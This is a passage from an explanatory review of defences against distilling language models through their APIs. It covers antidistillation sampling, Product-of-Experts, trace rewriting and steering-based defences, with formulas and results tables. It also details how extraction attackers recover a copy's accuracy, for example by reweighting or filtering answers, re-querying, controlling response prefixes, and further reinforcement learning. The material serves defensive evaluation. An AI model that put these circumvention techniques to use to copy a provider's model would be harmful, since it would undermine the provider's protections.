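2. It saves a second version of the proxy, with weights θ + hg, where h is a very small number. This version is slightly worse at the task.
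3. Each time the victim is about to write a token, both proxies compute a probability for every candidate token x. The provider calculates Δ(x) = [ log p(x; θ + hg) − log p(x; θ) ] / h, which is positive if the worsened proxy finds x more likely than the original does.
4. The victim draws its token with probability proportional to exp( log p_victim(x)/τ + λΔ(x) ), where τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence.

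Step 3 measures harm because the inner product is symmetric. Training the proxy on token x moves its weights in the direction ∇log p(x; θ). For a small move, the loss changes in proportion to the inner product of that direction with g. The same inner product is the rate at which log p(x; θ) rises when the weights move along g, and the provider can measure that rate directly with the two proxies. Otherwise, the provider would have to train and retest the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer.

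Suppose the victim is choosing among three tokens with Δ values of −1, 1 and 0, and τ is 1.

| Strength λ | Token A (Δ = −1) | Token B (Δ = 1) | Token C (Δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| 1 | 26% | 69% | 5% |

The defence is off at λ = 0. At λ = 1 the victim usually outputs B, although without the defence it assigns A almost three times the probability of B. If it had assigned 98 percent to A and 1.5 percent to B, A would still have a probability of 89 percent at λ = 1. The defence therefore changes the text most where the victim's predictions are uncertain.

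Raising the strength setting of antidistillation sampling lowers the copy's accuracy, but also the victim's. In Savani and colleagues' experiments, the method made the copy score worse than the starting model had before any training on the victim's answers, while the victim kept 70 percent accuracy. Raising the temperature made the copy do that badly only when the victim's own accuracy fell to 20 percent. Antidistillation sampling therefore preserves much more of the victim's accuracy, but the undefended victim scored about 90 percent, and few providers could accept a loss of 20 points.

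The damage also shows in the text. In one defended answer that Libon and colleagues print, the model correctly calculates that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then fills line after line with "xD". Hartman and colleagues call the method greedy because it tries to make each answer as harmful as possible separately instead of planning the attacker's whole training set.

### How many queries the attacker may make

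Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment to test how much the result depended on the attacker. They used the same 5,231 GSM8K problems and the same models: a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the victim, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy. They scored the copy with answer forcing and focused on settings where the victim kept at least 70 percent accuracy. At the strongest of these settings, the copy's accuracy fell by about 40 percent and the victim's by about 20 percent.

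Those figures assume an attacker who sends each problem once and trains on the unedited responses. Libon and colleagues first let the attacker delete repeated text before training, which takes no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. This alone raised the copy above its undistilled level at every setting in the range. By the effective-loss formula, the defence now reduced the attacker's gain from the theft but no longer eliminated it.

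They then let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong. When the total number of queries stayed the same, this made little difference, because each repeat used up a query that could have gone to another problem. When the attacker had twice as many queries as problems, it almost fully restored the copy's accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings. The same defence can therefore appear to reduce the copy's accuracy by 40 percent or by only a few percent, depending on how many queries the tester allows.

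To choose a number, Libon and colleagues propose a matched-utility budget. An honest user of a degraded service also gets wrong answers and also asks again, so the attacker should be allowed as many attempts per problem as the honest user needs:

Q = D × (average number of queries needed for a correct answer)

Q is the number of queries and D is the number of different problems, in this case 5,231. If every attempt has an independent 70 percent chance of being right, the average number of queries per problem is 1/0.7, or 1.43, and Q is about 7,470. If the chance is 90 percent for half the problems and 50 percent for the other half, the victim's accuracy is still 70 percent, but the average rises to 1.56 and Q to about 8,140.

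The matched budget grows with the strength of the defence, because honest users retry more when the service is more degraded. At the stronger settings in the range, this budget restored the copy's utility almost completely. Libon and colleagues interpolated the curve for the matched budget from the budgets they had tested. They also left out problems that the victim didn't solve within 16 attempts, so the true budget would be somewhat larger.

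The idea suits tasks where both sides can recognise a wrong answer. For example, a programmer and an attacker can both run the tests and ask again. It suits GSM8K less well, because an honest user with the answer key wouldn't need the model. Neither side can easily pick out bad hospital discharge letters, so honest users would suffer the full loss and the attacker couldn't select the good letters. The budget also matches only the rate of repeats. An honest user might ask 50 questions and an attacker 50 million, and a provider can still limit the total.

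Libon and colleagues also tested an attacker who could control how each response began. This control added about 5 points to the copy's accuracy at every query budget, and the copy recovered almost fully at all five settings with the larger budgets. Once the beginning was fixed, the victim predicted its later tokens with higher confidence, so the defence changed fewer of them. Some providers offer this control, while others have withdrawn it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A test of the defence is valid only for an API with the same controls.

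### The contest as a game

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe the contest as a minimax problem. The provider alters its model to make the answers as poor as possible for training, knowing that the attacker will then make the best use of them:

V(β, ρ) = min_{r within β of the victim} max_{a within ρ of r} E_{x ~ prompts, y ~ a(·|x)} [ v(x, y) ]

In this formula, r is the altered model the provider releases, and β limits how far it may depart from the original. The attacker chooses a, the mix of examples that the copy effectively learns from, and ρ limits how far that mix may depart from r. If ρ is 0, the attacker gives every answer equal weight. A larger ρ lets the attacker concentrate on the best answers, though never on answers that r couldn't have produced. Both limits use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability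 distributions differ.

The value v(x, y) says how much the copy gains from learning answer y to prompt x. One way to calculate it is

v(x, y) = −⟨ ∇L(θ), ∇log p(y | x; θ) ⟩

where θ now stands for the copy's weights and L for its loss on the task the attacker cares about. The value is positive if learning the answer moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. This is the quantity behind antidistillation sampling with the sign reversed, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

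For a given v, the provider and the attacker each have a simple best move. The provider multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(−λv), so valuable answers become rarer. The attacker multiplies each answer's weight in training by exp(ηv), so valuable answers count for more. If both used the same v, the attacker set η equal to λ, and there were unlimited answers to reweight, the two factors would cancel and the defence would have no effect. In practice, the attacker doesn't know the provider's v and may have only one answer to each problem, so some of the loss in the copy's utility remains.

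Allouah and colleagues measured how much remains, using the same victim, proxy and copy as before. They compared antidistillation sampling with a defence of their own, Product-of-Experts. It draws tokens with probability proportional to

p_victim(x)^(1−γ) × p_proxy(x)^γ

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The rule suppresses tokens that the victim finds much more likely than the proxy does, on the theory that these carry what a small model has yet to learn. It runs the proxy once per token and needs no gradients. The table gives accuracies in percent, and generation times relative to the undefended victim.

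| Test and defence | Victim | Copy, equal weights | Copy, reweighted | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

When the victim used antidistillation sampling, reweighting raised the copy's accuracy by 50 percent in relative terms on both GSM8K and MATH. When the victim used Product-of-Experts, the rise was 26 percent on GSM8K and 44 percent on MATH. Reweighting hardly improved copies of the undefended victim, so the gains came from undoing the defences rather than from better training.

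On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the victim's score by 5 points. It lowered the copy's score by 23 points with equal weights, but by only 5 after reweighting. Dao and colleagues measured 43.5 percent for the same Llama model before any training on a victim. The copy with equal weights scored 34 percent, below that baseline, so it wasn't worth making. The reweighted copy scored about 8 points above the baseline.

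Reweighting is also a mild form of adaptation, because the attacker sends no new queries and doesn't rewrite anything. Allouah and colleagues therefore call the recovered accuracy a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can get. Reweighting is more effective than discarding obviously bad answers, which in a separate run added only 2.6 points to the accuracy of the copy made under antidistillation sampling.

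After reweighting, Product-of-Experts and antidistillation sampling are about equally protective, since the 2-point difference between them on GSM8K is close to the variation between runs. Product-of-Experts takes less compute and produces better traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well a reader could check each step, from 1 to 5, and gave more high scores to Product-of-Experts than to antidistillation sampling. The ratings of a person who scored 30 of the traces without knowing their source differed from Claude's by 0.4 points on average.

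The strength of antidistillation sampling, λ, was also hard to set. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a proxy half that size and kept λ at 0.052, the victim's accuracy fell to 21 percent. Reducing λ to 0.027 brought it back to 82 percent.

### Two words of working

Trace rewriting has by far the best accuracy figures. The victim writes its answer, then a second language model rewrites the reasoning before the customer sees it. The researchers had a language model propose instructions for the rewriter and kept those that did the most harm to a set of proxy copies. On GSM8K, the victim's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 91.6 percent because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes, while the accuracy of a Llama copy fell from 57.7 to 8.6 percent.

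Allouah and colleagues then looked at the researchers' published rewrites of the GSM8K traces. The median length had dropped from 240 words to 2, and 72 percent of the traces had five words or fewer, so most customers would have received an answer with almost no working.

This explains the copy's low score, since training on two-word traces is nearly the same as training on final answers alone, for which the trace-rewriting paper reports 5.2 percent. The second condition didn't detect the loss of working because it counts only final answers. The researchers had required the rewriting to preserve the meaning of the whole response, which accuracy can't measure. A provider willing to give customers only two words of working could hide the trace instead and save the cost of the rewriter.

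The 49-point drop also overstates the attacker's loss. A copy at 8.6 percent is far worse than the same Llama model untouched, so the attacker would discard the data and keep the untouched model. Dao and colleagues put that model at 43.5 percent, which makes the effective loss about 14 points.

The researchers tested adaptive attackers. One paraphrased the traces before training, and another gave more weight to the informative steps. Both ended up with worse copies than an attacker who used the traces unchanged. These results are limited evidence of robustness, because neither method can restore steps that the rewriter deleted.

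### Measuring after further training

All the scores so far come from copies tested right after training on the victim's answers. A company building a competitive model usually trains it further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that testers should test copies after that step.

Javaheri and colleagues trained a copy with half a billion parameters on answers from a victim with 1.5 billion, using antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The victim lost 10, 30 and 86 percent of its accuracy at these settings. Directly after distillation, the defended copies were worse than one trained on normal answers. After reinforcement learning, the copies from the two weaker settings had almost caught up. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the copy, and it also left the victim of little use. The researchers think that even a 10 percent loss would probably stop a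 provider from deploying the defence.

Reinforcement learning can repair a copy as long as it sometimes gets a problem right. A copy with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in 16 independent attempts 81 percent of the time, and training can reinforce the successful attempt. With a 2 percent chance, it will succeed at least once only 28 percent of the time. A defence that makes correct solutions rarer without eliminating them can therefore halve a copy's accuracy before reinforcement learning but make little difference afterwards. In the experiments without a defence, distillation did more to raise the share of problems a model could solve within many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to raise its accuracy on a single attempt.

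In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, the copies made under the two weaker defences finished above a model that had only the reinforcement learning, so the altered answers still helped. This rules out, for their setting, the objection that enough reinforcement learning would bring any model to the same level, in which case the theft would have added nothing and the defence would be irrelevant.

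The finding may not hold everywhere. All the experiments were in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and the researchers used reinforcement learning after distillation only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. In OpenAI's experiment on security tasks, described earlier, a gap of 8 to 10 points remained between students trained on summaries and those trained on exact traces, even after a light round of reinforcement learning. Repairing a student this way is harder when no program can grade the work, as with discharge letters, and the score directly after distillation is then more useful to the tester.

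### The defences of October and November 2026

In October, Dao and colleagues published a defence that uses a small add-on, trained in advance, to shift the victim's token probabilities. It needs a proxy only during that training, not while the victim answers. Generation took 1.2 times as long as without a defence, compared with 3.5 times for antidistillation sampling in the same test.

They also tested an attacker who discards the 20% of traces to which the starting model assigns the lowest probability. The figures below are GSM8K accuracies in percent. In each row, the victim's accuracy was nearly the same under both defences.

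| Victim | New defence, all traces | New defence, filtered | Antidistillation sampling, all traces | Antidistillation sampling, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| 84 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 79 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| 65 | 34.2 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 41.3 |

The filter recovered more as the new defence got stronger, from 0.9 points in the top row to 10.4 in the bottom one. A copy of the undefended victim averaged 57.5 percent, so the attacker who filters loses about 6 points in the third row. The victim loses 8 to 10 points there, judging by the 87 to 89 percent that other studies report for it undefended. Each result comes from a single training run. One copy made under antidistillation sampling scored 61.0 percent, more than the undefended average, so gaps of three or four points may be chance. Dao and colleagues say they haven't tested attackers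 who paraphrase the traces or check them with a verifier.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a defence that alters answers only for users the provider already suspects. As the victim model generates an answer, the provider adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, which pushes the answer into one of four styles. In one style, the answer digresses into an irrelevant problem. In another, it starts down a wrong path and then corrects itself. The style changes from request to request. Across two mathematics tests, copies lost roughly 6 to 12 percent of their accuracy.

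The damaged traces became good training data again after a capable 14-billion-parameter model tidied the text, but not after light paraphrasing. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge this and present the defence as a way to raise the attacker's costs.

Altering answers only for suspected attackers makes the second condition much easier to meet. If the provider wrongly suspects 1 percent of honest customers, and altered answers are 10 points worse, honest customers lose an average of 0.1 points, but those wrongly suspected lose 10.

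The defence depends on detecting the attacker's queries, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume is possible but don't test. When they altered half of a copy's training answers or fewer, the copy did about as well as one made without the defence. Performance fell markedly only when they altered three quarters. To work against the July operation against OpenAI, which averaged four prompts per user over two days, a detector would have to recognise most of the traffic. A provider that could do this could ban the accounts instead. Ngo and Chattopadhyay reply that a banned attacker opens new accounts, whereas a deceived one keeps paying for bad data. But the attacker is deceived only until they test a copy, so the advantage over a ban is temporary.

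Javaheri and colleagues also favour looking at many related queries together. A single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or someone building a rival model, so a defence that removes steps from the proof harms both.

### Which attackers a measured drop applies to

If a tester's copy of a defended model scores 34 percent, any attacker who can do everything the tester did can get a copy that scores at least as high. The provider needs to know the highest score an attacker could reach, but finding it would require testing the attacker's best response to the defence, and nobody can try every response.

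A defence's effectiveness also depends on the extraction method. Liu and colleagues found this when they tested antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting and a third defence against several extraction attacks, keeping the queries and training procedure fixed for each comparison. A large drop in utility for an attacker who trains once on the answers as they arrive shows only that the defence works against that kind of attacker. This might describe a small firm with little computing power and no way to check answers, but it doesn't describe the laboratories accused in 2026. DeepSeek is known for its reinforcement learning, and the American agencies allege that Chinese distillers already check the victim's answers for signs of tampering.

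A defence may still cost the attacker money even if the attacker recovers all the lost accuracy. For example, if it forces the attacker to double a campaign of 100 million exchanges at 4 cents each, the attack costs another 4 million dollars and gives the provider more traffic in which to spot it. A tester can report this by stating the cheapest way for the attacker to make the copy more useful again than their next-best alternative.

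A small loss that survives adaptation can also protect the victim better than a large one that doesn't. In the earlier example, the victim scores 90, the copy 80 and the free model 78. If a defence lowered the victim's and the copy's scores by 5 points each, as antidistillation sampling did on GSM8K after reweighting, the victim would score 85 and the copy 75. Customers would still have a reason to pay for the victim, but the copy would be worse than the free model. If a defence instead lowered the copy's score by 23 points and the attacker could reverse the whole loss, the copy would score 80 again and still be better than the free model.
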